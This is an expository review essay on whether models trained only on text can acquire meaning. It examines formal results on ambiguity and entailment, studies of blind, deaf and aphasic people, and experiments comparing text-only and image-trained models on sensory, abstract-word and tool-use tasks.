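Context made the language harder to learn, but the network still learned a good deal of it. This is consistent with the theorem, which proves that some context-dependent languages cannot be emulated but does not show how many. The network's design also mattered. A network that learned by filling in gaps, rather than by predicting what comes next, did no better than chance on the context-dependent version.

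The content of the training text mattered even more. When Wu and colleagues left out trivial statements of the form "a = a", the network's accuracy on the easy language also fell to chance. A network can train on many true statements about what equals what and still not learn what "equals" means if the text omits the obvious cases.

English has its own context-dependent expressions. Superman and Clark Kent are the same man, but "Lois Lane believes Superman is a hero" can be true when "Lois Lane believes Clark Kent is a hero" is false. Wu and colleagues found no evidence that GPT-2 or BERT represented such differences. Both models date from before 2020, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

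### What one utterance leaves open

In *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, Cheng and Cotterell (2026) ask how well any listener could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. Their answer applies no matter how much text the listener has learned from.

Let $M$ now stand for the meaning that the speaker intends, $U$ for the utterance, and $C$ for the context, which is everything other than the current utterance. $H(M \mid U)$ is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains, on average, once the listener has the utterance. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. This uncertainty has two parts:

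$$H(M \mid U) = H(M \mid U, C) + I(M; C \mid U)$$

$H(M \mid U, C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who knows both the words and the context. $I(M; C \mid U)$ is the uncertainty that the context removes. People usually understand each other when they share a context, so Cheng and Cotterell assume that $H(M \mid U, C)$ is small. Under this assumption, the context removes most of the uncertainty that remains after hearing the words.

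Suppose two people are carrying a sofa. One wants to move or tilt it, towards either the window or the wall. The four possibilities are equally likely, so there are two bits of uncertainty. That person says "Move it left." This rules out tilting, but whether "left" means towards the window or the wall depends on which way the speaker is facing. A listener who has only the words is left with two equally likely meanings, or one bit of uncertainty, which seeing the speaker would remove. So $H(M \mid U) = 1$, $H(M \mid U, C) = 0$ and $I(M; C \mid U) = 1$.

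From the remaining uncertainty, Cheng and Cotterell derive a ceiling on $p$, the probability that a listener with only the words identifies the right meaning:

$$p \le 1 - \frac{H(M \mid U) - H_2(p)}{\log_2(|\mathcal{M}| - 1)}$$

Here $|\mathcal{M}|$ is the number of possible meanings, and $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$. Since $p$ appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest value of $p$ that satisfies the inequality. With four meanings and one bit of uncertainty, the ceiling is about 0.81.

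The true limit in the sofa example is 0.5, because nobody can do better than guess between the window and the wall. The ceiling is much higher because it depends only on the amount of uncertainty, not on how that uncertainty is spread over the meanings. A listener who thinks one meaning is 81% likely and the other three about 6% each also has one bit of uncertainty, and that listener would be right 81% of the time. The ceiling is therefore correct but can be very loose, so a model that scores below it may be far from the best possible score or may already have reached it.

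### Dropped pronouns and colour chips

In Mandarin, speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can work out who they mean. After dinner with a friend, for example, someone can ask whether the friend has any chewing gum without saying "you". Cheng and Cotterell took 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles, each with one pronoun, which was dropped in 20.3% of them. The task was to name the right pronoun, out of 12, from the line alone. A baseline that copied the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time, so the guess was right for about a quarter of the dropped pronouns.

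Cheng and Cotterell then trained small networks to predict the pronoun from the internal states of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Three had learned from text, and the other three could also process images. None did much better than the baseline, and all stayed below the calculated ceiling, which the paper gives as 0.93 in a figure and 0.94 in its main text.

The whole line may reveal more than that ceiling allows. Cheng and Cotterell count 13 possible forms of the utterance, the 12 pronouns and a gap, so they seem to have calculated the remaining uncertainty from the pronoun's place in the sentence alone. The other words can help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I". A listener who used such clues well could, in principle, beat 0.93.

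The other test used a game in which two people see the same three colour chips. One describes a target chip, for instance as "darkish red", and the other has to click on it. Cheng and Cotterell took 38,975 successful rounds and tried to reconstruct the target's exact colour from the description. They scaled each of the colour space's three dimensions to run from 0 to 1, and counted a guess as correct if it was less than 0.2 from the target. The calculated ceiling on accuracy was 0.70, and every model scored below it. The human listeners had a much easier task, since they only had to pick one chip out of three.

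The 0.70 figure is less secure than the formula for a fixed list of meanings, because the proof for continuous meanings has a gap. The proof divides the space into regions around reference points that are at least twice the tolerance apart. It then assumes that a guess within the tolerance of the true meaning must fall in the same region, but near a border the two can fall in different regions.

Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 2, with reference points at 0, 1 and 2 and a tolerance of 0.5. A speaker means 0.49 or 0.51 equally often, and the words don't reveal which. A listener who always guesses 0.5 is always within the tolerance. But 0.49 belongs to the region around 0 and 0.51 to the region around 1, so this listener can get the region right only half the time. The formula gives a ceiling of about 0.77, yet the listener scores 1. The colour result may still be roughly right, but it is an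 estimate, not a proven limit.

### How much of this is about text

Although the title of Cheng and Cotterell's paper is about learning language from text, the ceiling depends on what the listener has available when the utterance arrives, not on how the listener learned. The three models that could process images faced the same limit as the three that couldn't, because all six received a single line of text. A person fluent in Mandarin would face it too if given only one subtitle. The result supports the claim that listeners need context, which is different from the claim that they need to have learned language through perception.

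Much context is itself text. In Cheng and Cotterell's model, context includes the earlier conversation, so a system that reads the whole script already has part of the context that the theorem excludes. For many dropped pronouns, the previous line would be enough. The system still lacks context that nobody put into words, such as which way someone is facing. A listener can ask about that and get the answer as text, but Cheng and Cotterell leave this out because they analyse a single message in one direction.

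They note that their work and that of Merrill and colleagues use very different methods, yet both identify contact with something outside language as the missing ingredient. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because words could have supplied what was missing in both cases. In the proof about `M`, the missing ingredient is the value of a number, which one more sentence could have stated. In "Move it left", it is a fact about the room, which either a camera or the words "I'm facing the window" could supply.

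### Entailment from an ideal language model

Other theorems are more favourable to learning from text. One sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. For example, "John has at least two cats" entails "John has at least one cat". Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove that these relations are reflected in how often people write one sentence after another.

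They begin with an unrealistic speaker who picks at random from all the sentences that the speaker believes. For text by such speakers, $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$p(xy) = p(xx)$$

which means that $y$ is as likely to follow $x$ as $x$ is to follow itself. Suppose John is equally likely to have no cats, one cat or two, and the language contains only "John has no cats", "John has at least one cat" and "John has at least two cats". If he has two, the speaker has two true sentences to choose from. Otherwise there is only one.

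The speaker can say "at least two" twice in a row only if John has two cats, so the probability of that sequence is 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. "At least two" followed by "at least one" has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" twice in a row has a probability of 5/12, because it is the only thing the speaker can say if John has one cat. "At least one" followed by "at least two" has a probability of 1/12, which is different, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". Someone who knew only these frequencies could tell which sentence entails the other without knowing what a cat is.

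Real people don't pick true sentences at random. They try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, so they rarely say "I have two cats. I have a cat." For speakers who always follow these principles, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen prove that $x$ entails $y$ exactly when

$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\$)} = \frac{p(yy)}{p(y\$)}$$

where $\$$ marks the end of the text. Roughly, $y$ adds as little after $x$ as it does after $y$ itself.

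This doesn't contradict the theorem about `M`, because the learner in that proof gets only finitely many yes-or-no answers, while an ideal language model has the exact probability of every possible text, which no finite amount of reading could provide. By the paper's estimate, testing entailment between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would require about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would require about $10^{17}$. A language model can estimate the probability of sentences that weren't in its training data, but the formula relies on how often people repeat themselves word for word, and ordinary training does little to make a model's estimates of that accurate.

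A more general theorem in the same paper drops the assumptions about speakers. As long as a difference in meaning changes the probability of at least one text, an ideal model's probabilities contain enough information to recover any relation between the meanings of sentences. It is therefore hard to argue that text lacks this information altogether. But the proof gives no method for extracting the information, and doesn't show whether any computer program could.

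Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested the formula on real models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, using standard collections of sentence pairs. The probabilities distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction from the one predicted. The theory predicts that sentences that follow logically from what came before will be less likely than others, and they were mostly more likely. The original prediction held for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

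The explanation seems to be that people repeat themselves far more than Grice's principles allow. In samples from books, Wikipedia, news, reviews and a question-and-answer site, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences followed logically from the five sentences before them. A speaker who always avoided redundancy would produce such sentences at most about 0.001% of the time. One reviewer said their beer came with a lemon in it, then immediately added "Not an orange- a lemon". Others ended a list of complaints by saying they were disappointed.

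Merrill and colleagues think summaries and conclusions like these may explain the reversal, but they can't rule out errors in the models' probabilities. They also report a correction to the 2022 theorem, whose test can mistake a near-contradiction for an entailment.

So the theory was wrong about how people write, but the models had still learned a connection between meaning and probability. Models that predicted text better were generally also better at detecting entailment on the standard collections. This partly supports the premise in Lupyan et al.'s argument that a learner predicts varied text best if it models what produced it, but even at their best, the models' probabilities were an imperfect guide to entailment.

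### Concepts behind the text

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, ask what a network would have to represent in order to predict text perfectly. In their model, hidden concepts such as the topic or the writer's mood generate both the text so far and the next token. They prove that, under certain conditions, the internal state of a perfect predictor has approximately the form

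$$f(x) \approx A\,[\log p(c_i \mid x)]_i + b$$

where $x$ is the text so far, each $c_i$ is one possible combination of concepts, and $A$ and $b$ are the same for every text. The state is therefore a set of weighted sums of the log probabilities of the concepts, given the text. Liu and colleagues report that experiments on simulated data and on three families of real models are consistent with this.

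The conditions are demanding, because the text and its next token together must almost determine the concepts, and the network's predictions must match the true probabilities. The formula may also lose a lot of information. Twenty yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations, while a model's internal state typically consists of thousands of numbers, so in general one can't recover the probability of every combination from the state.

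The state reflects how likely each concept is given the text, which may be far from enough to identify the right one. "Move it left" is too ambiguous to meet the theorem's conditions, but even a perfect predictor could at best assign equal probability to the window and the wall. This agrees with Cheng and Cotterell.

A listener with only an even chance of guessing what the speaker meant may still be able to show good judgement. Cheng and Cotterell's ceiling limits how often a listener can work out the meaning, and the theorem about `M` limits which equalities a learner can establish, but neither limits how sensibly a listener behaves when the meaning is unclear. Someone who can't tell which way to move a sofa should ask "your left or mine?" before pushing, and a model could learn from text to ask such questions.

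## Evidence from people who lack a sense or lack language

People born blind learn about colour almost entirely from what other people say. The philosopher John Locke doubted that they could learn much this way. He thought a blind person might repeat that marigolds are yellow while believing that yellow was a texture. Deaf people who grow up without a sign language have the reverse problem, since they can see and handle things but have no established vocabulary for them. Neither group is much like a language model, but they are real learners, unlike the idealised ones in the theorems.

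### What animals look like

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 20 sighted adults, with another 35 sighted people online for comparison. Participants put the names of animals in order of size and height, and sorted 30 animals into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

On average, the blind group ranked the animals by size and height almost exactly as the sighted groups did, but individual blind participants varied much more than sighted ones. A blind participant's size ranking agreed with the online group's 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for a sighted participant. Blind and sighted participants both knew that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants consistently judged bears larger than cows.

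For the sorting task, Kim and colleagues calculated how often each group put any two animals in the same pile, then correlated the two groups' results. A correlation of 1 would mean the groups followed the same pattern, and 0 would mean their patterns were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour.

This is surprising, because colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Sighted participants labelled their colour piles "white" or "black and white", while their labels for shape were long and differed from person to person. If blind people mainly remembered descriptions they had heard, they should have done best on colour.

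Kim and colleagues think that blind people work out what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe differed most in shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, a sensible guess about a mammal. They were also more likely than sighted participants to say that sharks have scales (55% against 20%). Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily, so guessing from the kind of animal was more accurate here than relying on sight.

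An animal's colour is hard to guess from the kind of animal it is, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but have little else in common. Another possible explanation is that people rarely mention animals' colours. Kim and colleagues knew of no evidence for this, though Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis argued the same year that sighted people's language doesn't help in learning typical animal colours. Locke's explanation was that a blind person has felt round things but has never experienced anything like white, and Kim and colleagues can't fully rule that out.

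### Why things have their colours

Blind people are much better at explaining why objects have the colours they do than at naming those colours. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, tested 20 adults born blind and 19 sighted adults. Barratt (2021), in *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, reports that only half of the blind participants gave yellow as a common colour for a banana, while nearly all the sighted ones did. Yet both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

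Participants might have picked this up from remarks about strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers also invented objects. They described a remote island with green gems called "Enlies", which the islanders used for power, and yellow devices for spraying chemicals around the home. Participants judged how likely the next object of each kind was to be the same colour, and the two groups again gave similar answers. Participants could not have remembered the colours of invented objects, so they must have been applying a general idea of why things have the colours they do.

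Blind and sighted participants also gave similar explanations. For objects whose colour has a purpose, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter mentioned visibility. Trott's *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)* quotes an example about polar bears from the 2021 paper. Both groups referred to the Arctic, but almost all the sighted participants said that white fur provides camouflage, while some blind participants said that polar bears are black to absorb heat. The second answer is wrong about the fur, but the reasoning is good. The usual worry about language models is the opposite, that they give the right answer without a reason people would recognise.

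Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a version of GPT-4 to estimate how many colours various objects have. The researchers describe this version as trained only on text. The objects came in 30 pairs, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair many colours would help one object do its job but not the other.

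Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. Hauptman and colleagues used 40 of the sighted participants as a reference group. On average, the other sighted participants' estimates correlated with the reference group's at 0.72, and the blind participants' at 0.59. GPT-4's estimates correlated at an average of 0.5 with those of the blind participants and also with those of the sighted participants.

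A finer test used the difference in colours within each pair. GPT-4's differences correlated with the blind group's at 0.6, but not reliably with the sighted group's. Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people and the model learn about colour in partly different ways. GPT-4's closer match with blind participants also fits the simpler idea that both had to rely on words.

The model and the blind participants have different strengths, however. Hauptman and colleagues point out that GPT-4 readily produces arbitrary facts it could have memorised from huge amounts of text, such as that axolotls are pink. Blind people hear far less language and often miss such facts, so they depend more on working things out. GPT-4 may do this too, but its explanations are poor evidence that it does, since it justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen" although it had never seen one.

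### Growing up without a shared language

According to Lupyan et al., children who are born deaf and have no contact with a conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think. In a common test of theory of mind, someone puts a toy in a box and leaves the room, and another person moves the toy to a cupboard. A participant who understands false beliefs will say that the first person will look in the box.

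Gagne and Coppola (2017), cited by Lupyan et al., studied deaf adults who used homesign, a system of gestures that deaf people develop when they have no sign language to learn. They concluded that, without linguistic input, seeing other people interact does not lead to an understanding of false beliefs. These adults had sight, working bodies and a lifetime of watching other people. The finding is a serious problem for the view that judgement about people comes mainly from perception and action, because someone who can't tell what a colleague wrongly believes will often misjudge how the colleague will take an email.

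*Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* (Sak-Wernicka, 2015) tested blind and sighted people on the intentions, feelings and beliefs of people in natural conversations. The groups did not differ in their ability to reason about other minds, or about what one person thinks another person thinks, but they differed in which mental states they recognised. Sak-Wernicka attributes this to blind people having less information during a conversation. For example, they may miss a raised eyebrow, but they understand what it means if somebody mentions it.

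People who grow up without language usually miss much else too, including most of what others would have told them. Lupyan et al. suggest that language may help by providing this information, since people mostly learn what others are thinking by being told. If so, the deaf participants may have lacked information about minds rather than a special mental tool that only language provides. The distinction hardly matters for a language model, because text contains both language and a vast amount of what people have said they were thinking.

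The spatial difficulties are more surprising, as these children could see and move around. Lupyan et al. cite a similar finding about number from Spaepen and colleagues (2011): people without number words struggle to represent exact quantities even when they live in a culture that uses numbers. Seeing and handling objects does not seem to be enough to teach someone the difference between, say, eight and nine.

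### Losing language as an adult

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often from a stroke. Most people with aphasia learned to think while they had language and lost it later, so studying them makes a different test possible.

Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, studied two men with severe aphasia, S.A. (aged 78) and G.S. (aged 50). Both scored about as well as guessing on grammar tests, and had great trouble working out who splashed whom in "The diver splashed the dolphin". They also tried to discover rules that turned one list of numbers into another, such as reversing the list. S.A. found 19 out of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 out of 40, and neither differed significantly from a comparison group of 40 people without aphasia. On puzzles with a missing geometric pattern, they scored 25 and 26 out of 30, well above average for their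 ages.

Two people is a small sample, but severe aphasia of this kind is rare, and even one clear case is strong evidence that adults don't need grammar to solve such problems. It is less clear what the cases show about individual words. Kean and colleagues stress the men's loss of grammar, whereas Lupyan et al. consider vocabulary more important.

Kean and colleagues also scanned 29 adults without aphasia, using functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They first located each person's language areas by finding where sentences produced a stronger response than strings of made-up words. They then gave three reasoning tasks, each to between 17 and 23 of the participants.

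The language areas responded slightly more when participants worked out a number rule than when they applied one, but the increase was less than a quarter as strong as the response to sentences. Harder pattern puzzles did not reliably increase activity in these areas compared with easy ones. The language areas were active while participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises, since they had to read the premises, but harder logic did not make these areas more active. Other parts of the brain did respond to the harder problems.

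Some evidence from aphasia, however, suggests that language helps people think. Lupyan et al. cite studies in which people with aphasia did poorly on reasoning tasks that seem to need no words, or had trouble picking out a single feature, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share. They also cite experiments in which interfering with people's use of language made it harder for them to learn rules.

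Kean and colleagues reply that a stroke can easily damage neighbouring areas used for reasoning. They add that many interference experiments lack an equally difficult task without words for comparison, so distraction alone may explain the poorer performance. These are good reasons to give more weight to S.A. and G.S. than to patients who lost both language and reasoning. But they don't show that words never help, and Kean and colleagues accept that people can use words, digits or diagrams to keep track of intermediate results.

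### What the brain evidence can decide

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) used findings of this sort to argue, in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, that people use language to share thoughts and not to have them. Others think this goes too far. The philosopher Guy Dove told The New York Times (2024) that people thinking about democracy might rehearse conversations about it, so language can enhance thought even if thought doesn't require it. Watumull (2024) makes a stronger claim than Dove in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts.

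Lupyan et al. object that language could have helped build an ability even if the two now rely on separate brain areas. As people become skilled with language, processes such as grammar become specialised and end up in their own areas. Language models similarly develop specialised circuits for making verbs agree with nouns. Lupyan et al. say it would be a mistake to conclude from this that a model's ability to diagnose patients is independent of language, because the model learned to do it from text.

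Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate whether people use language while thinking from whether they need language to learn how to think. The scans and the two men with aphasia are evidence about the first question. They provide very little evidence about the second, because both men, S.A. and G.S., had spoken English for decades before their injuries. Kean and colleagues say that their work does not address how children learn to reason, and they accept that language can help people learn abstract ideas.

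The deaf participants are better evidence about learning. Theory of mind is the clearest case. People who grow up without language have difficulty with it, but Lupyan et al. report that people who lose language as adults show no pronounced deficit. We would expect this if language helps to build the ability but isn't needed to use it afterwards.

Studies of young children don't settle whether logic depends on language. Kean and colleagues describe one report that infants who can't yet speak reason by elimination, and another that children as old as two and a half fail simple problems of this kind. These failures could mean that logic depends on language, or that the tasks demand more attention and self-control than a toddler has.

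Knowing whether people need language to reason would not settle what a language model can learn. Even if adults reason without language, a network trained on text could still develop non-linguistic machinery for reasoning. And even if children need language to develop some abilities, language alone may not be enough, because children also have eyes, hands and families. The brain studies also used tasks very different from everyday judgement. One was finding the rule behind a list of numbers, which has a definite answer, whereas there often isn't one when deciding whether a joke is suitable for a funeral.

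### Losing one sense and losing all of them

The blindness studies are the best evidence in this section that words can replace perception, but they show words replacing only one sense. Trott warns against treating blind people and language models as comparable, and takes the findings to challenge only the claim that understanding visual words strictly requires seeing. Blind people still touch things, hear them, move among them and live with other people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* examines how far touch makes up for missing sight when blind people understand words.

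Colour is the hardest case to explain by the other senses, because nobody can feel or hear it. Blind people still learn about colour, but what they learn influences their other judgements less than it does for sighted people. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but hold it less strongly than sighted people. Kim and colleagues describe earlier work in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging how similar two things were.

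Blind people can also use their other senses to understand what they hear about colour. A blind person who learns that red is a "warm" colour has felt warmth, and one who has burned a hand on a stove has a good idea why a warning light should be hard to miss. A model trained only on text has to learn about warmth and burns from text too.

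## Experiments comparing models trained with and without perception

People associate the word "flower" with a smell, the feel of petals and usually pleasant feelings. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested which of these kinds of association a model can learn from text. They asked four language models to rate about 4,442 words on scales that psychologists had already used with people.

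### Rating words as people do

In one of the earlier surveys, 829 people rated words on nine scales. Xu and colleagues used seven of these scales, which they call non-sensorimotor, including how pleasant, how exciting and how easy to imagine something is. In the other survey, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience what a word stands for through each of six senses (including sensations inside the body, such as hunger) and through movements of five parts of the body.

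People disagree with one another about such ratings, so Xu and colleagues didn't require a model to match the human average. Their individual-level test works like this:

1. Take two people who rated the same words and correlate their ratings on one scale. Doing this for many pairs shows how well people agree with each other.
2. Correlate the ratings from each run of a model with each person's ratings in the same way.
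3. Check whether the model agrees with people less well, on average, than people agree with each other.

A model passes on a scale if the test detects no shortfall. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on text and images. The table gives the number of passes.

| Kind of scale | All four models | GPT-4 | The other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
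| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Passing this test is a fairly modest achievement, because a model whose ratings fall near the average of many people can agree with each of them better than they agree with each other. All four models did so for pleasantness. But the test could detect much smaller shortfalls on the non-sensorimotor scales, which had 22,730 pairs of people to compare, than on the senses, which had only 105 each. The models still did best on the non-sensorimotor scales, so the pattern is hard to attribute to chance.

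Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. People may rarely write about which parts of the body they use, or learning about movement may depend on moving. The experiment doesn't show which is right, but if it's the first, more text of the right kind would help. For human-like judgement, the non-sensorimotor scales probably matter more. Someone deciding whether an email is rude needs to know how unpleasant a word is, and has little need to know how much people experience it with their torso.

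### What the images added

Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, and Gemini with PaLM, to see whether training on images had helped. They used people's ratings to measure how closely each of the 18 scales is related to vision. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. The image-trained models, GPT-4 and Gemini, improved most on the scales related to vision. A scale's correlation with vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM.

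These models differ in much more than whether they trained on images. Their developers haven't published the details, but the later models probably also had more and better text. Gemini trained on images too, yet it failed every sensory and motor test. On taste, GPT-4's agreement with people was only 0.05 standard deviations below the human level, compared with 2.79 for GPT-3.5, and training on images can hardly explain that improvement. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a newer model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as confirmation that models still struggle with the senses, but DeepSeek-V3 has no image input, so the result also suggests that a model can reach GPT-4's level without images.

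The wording of the questions also matters. When Xu and colleagues asked how strongly the model experienced things, it replied that it had no body, so they asked how strongly "human beings" experience them. A dentist who has never had toothache could answer such a question well. The question is a fair test of whether a model gives the answers people give, but it gives little evidence of whether the model arrives at them in the same way. The GPT ratings date from mid-2023, so the totals describe old models.

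Marjieh and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that language models predict people's sensory judgements in six modalities. Thomas Griffiths, one of that study's authors, discusses it in *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, a symposium paper by Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues. He sees such work as a way to find out how much of sensory experience language captures, and still thinks language falls short. The two studies are compatible, because a model can predict people's judgements fairly well but agree with a person less closely than another person would.

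Even the form of a word carries some sensory information. SENSE, the system described in *Words that make SENSE* (2026), predicts sensory and motor ratings from word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. Its ratings of made-up words correlated with how often people selected those words, at 0.69 for hearing and 0.56 for sight. There was no reliable correlation for smell or mouth movements. No text describes what a made-up word refers to, so SENSE must have relied on the word's resemblance to real ones.

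### What comes to mind for abstract words

People often explain even abstract words such as "justice" through experience, such as a memory of being cheated. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to give four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. Then they checked whether the words that drew many answers of one kind from people also drew many of that kind from the models.

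The models' responses mostly did not match people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. Models gave far more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings. Larger models were no closer to people, and models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. A second experiment with other words and categories gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.33 for the best model and 0.91 between groups of people.

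When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked models to rate 751 nouns on 14 given dimensions, such as emotion, colour and morality, the best model reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models did better on this task. They conclude that the models have much of the information but don't use it as people do when answering freely. That could matter for everyday judgement, where the hard part is often thinking of a consideration nobody has mentioned. A model might rate "redundancy" as highly emotional when asked, but still draft an impersonal letter about redundancies.

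The gap between models and people is probably smaller than the figures of 0.37 and 0.97 suggest. The human figure compares one group's average with another's, whereas running a model ten times is more like asking one person ten times. One person's answers would also match a group's average much less well than another group's average would. Xu and colleagues used an easier standard, comparing models with individuals. The people in the first experiment also responded to German words, while the models responded to English translations.

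The gap also doesn't show what happens without perception, because the models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which can all process images. Chlapanis and colleagues doubt that more text will close the gap, but the images these models had evidently didn't close it either.

### Hammering a nail with a saucepan

Recognizing an object's affordances, the actions it makes possible, is one of the abilities that psychologists have most closely tied to having a body. In 2000, Glenberg and Robertson used sentences about a man drying his feet with his shirt or his glasses to show that people notice which objects would work. A statistical model of word use, built from text, did not distinguish them. Jones and colleagues repeated the test in 2022 with GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, and found that it partly distinguished them, though less well than people.

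A model could pass that test by remembering what people usually do with shirts. In *Reasoning about Affordances*, Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025) therefore wrote 20 problems in which the usual tool is missing and the best substitute has no obvious connection with it. The options for hammering a nail include a screwdriver and a saw, which often appear near hammers in text, and a saucepan, which would actually work. In another problem, the best option for carrying water is a swimming cap.

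In the first experiment, GPT-4o averaged 85% when it evaluated each object before choosing, almost the same as the 100 human participants. The second experiment had 296 participants and more models:

| | Four options in words | Nine options in words | Four options as pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | 79.1% | 85.3% |
| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 71.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 65.3% | 47.3% |
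| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 32.3% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 35.3% | not tested |

With four options in words, evaluating each object first raised GPT-4o to 86.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 81.0%.

GPT-3.5's answers often contained the relevant fact but failed to apply it to a new use. One answer rejected the swimming cap because it is designed to keep water out, whereas GPT-4o's answer was that someone could turn the cap upside down and fill it. A person would give that kind of reason, and a memorised list of uses for swimming caps probably wouldn't include it.

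Both GPT models failed a problem about cutting a cucumber into cubes without a knife. While 80% of people chose a ruler, the models usually chose a peeler and answered that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people know from handling such objects that a thin, hard edge goes through soft food. This is a plausible example of something people seldom write down, but it is only one problem out of 20.

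GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were both trained on images, so their success shows only that a model can solve most of these problems without a body. Claude 3 Sonnet can also process images but did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, so that ability doesn't guarantee success. 65% of participants in the first experiment said they solved the problems by picturing them, but seeing pictures of the objects helped neither people nor Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

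Yiu and colleagues, who designed the original version of the task, interpret results like these differently. In 2023 they found that GPT-4 chose correctly 75.9% of the time, compared with 85.2% for children and 95.7% for adults, and suggested that learning from text may not be enough. Gjerde and colleagues reply that the children trailed the adults by more than GPT-4 trailed the children, yet people don't take this as evidence that children can't improvise tools.

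In the talk *Large Language Models are impressive but we still need grounding*, Bergen asks how much of the variation in people's answers a model can predict. Models left some of it unexplained in studies of affordances, of understanding other minds and of the situations that sentences describe. Bergen infers that, on present evidence, people use something beyond the statistics of language. This is evidence about how people think, and a model could still give sensible answers without predicting all of that variation. Some of the variation may also be unexplained because these particular models failed to learn everything they could from text, and Bergen leaves open which model would fairly represent all that language can teach.

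### The same model before and after images

Many developers build a vision-trained model by connecting a finished text model to a network that processes images, then training the combination further. Comparing the model before and after this step comes much closer to isolating the effect of perception than comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because the two versions share an architecture and the original training text. The extra training also includes captions, questions and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate perception completely.

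In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people can answer by imagining a sight, sound, texture, taste or smell. Across the four pairs of models they compared directly, the vision-trained version scored only 2.32 percentage points higher on average than its counterpart. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of all the models they tested, at 69%, while people scored 86%.

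All of that gap came from questions about vision, the only sense that the image training covered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92% on questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, slightly higher than people (88%). On visual questions it scored 60%, compared with 85% for people. The best model score on those questions was 61%, from Qwen-Max, which Yang and colleagues class as text-only.

The kinds of questions used explain much of this. A model can judge whether frying fish is louder than steaming it from a fact that cooks often mention. Many of the visual questions require a mental transformation, such as working out which way the opening of a 7 faces after a 45-degree turn, or whether the elbows are above the hips when someone stands with their hands behind their back. The models struggled mainly with space, more than with the senses as such. In Lupyan and colleagues' symposium, Anna Ivanova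 similarly reports that language models consistently lack physical and spatial knowledge, while text contains a surprising amount about social concepts.

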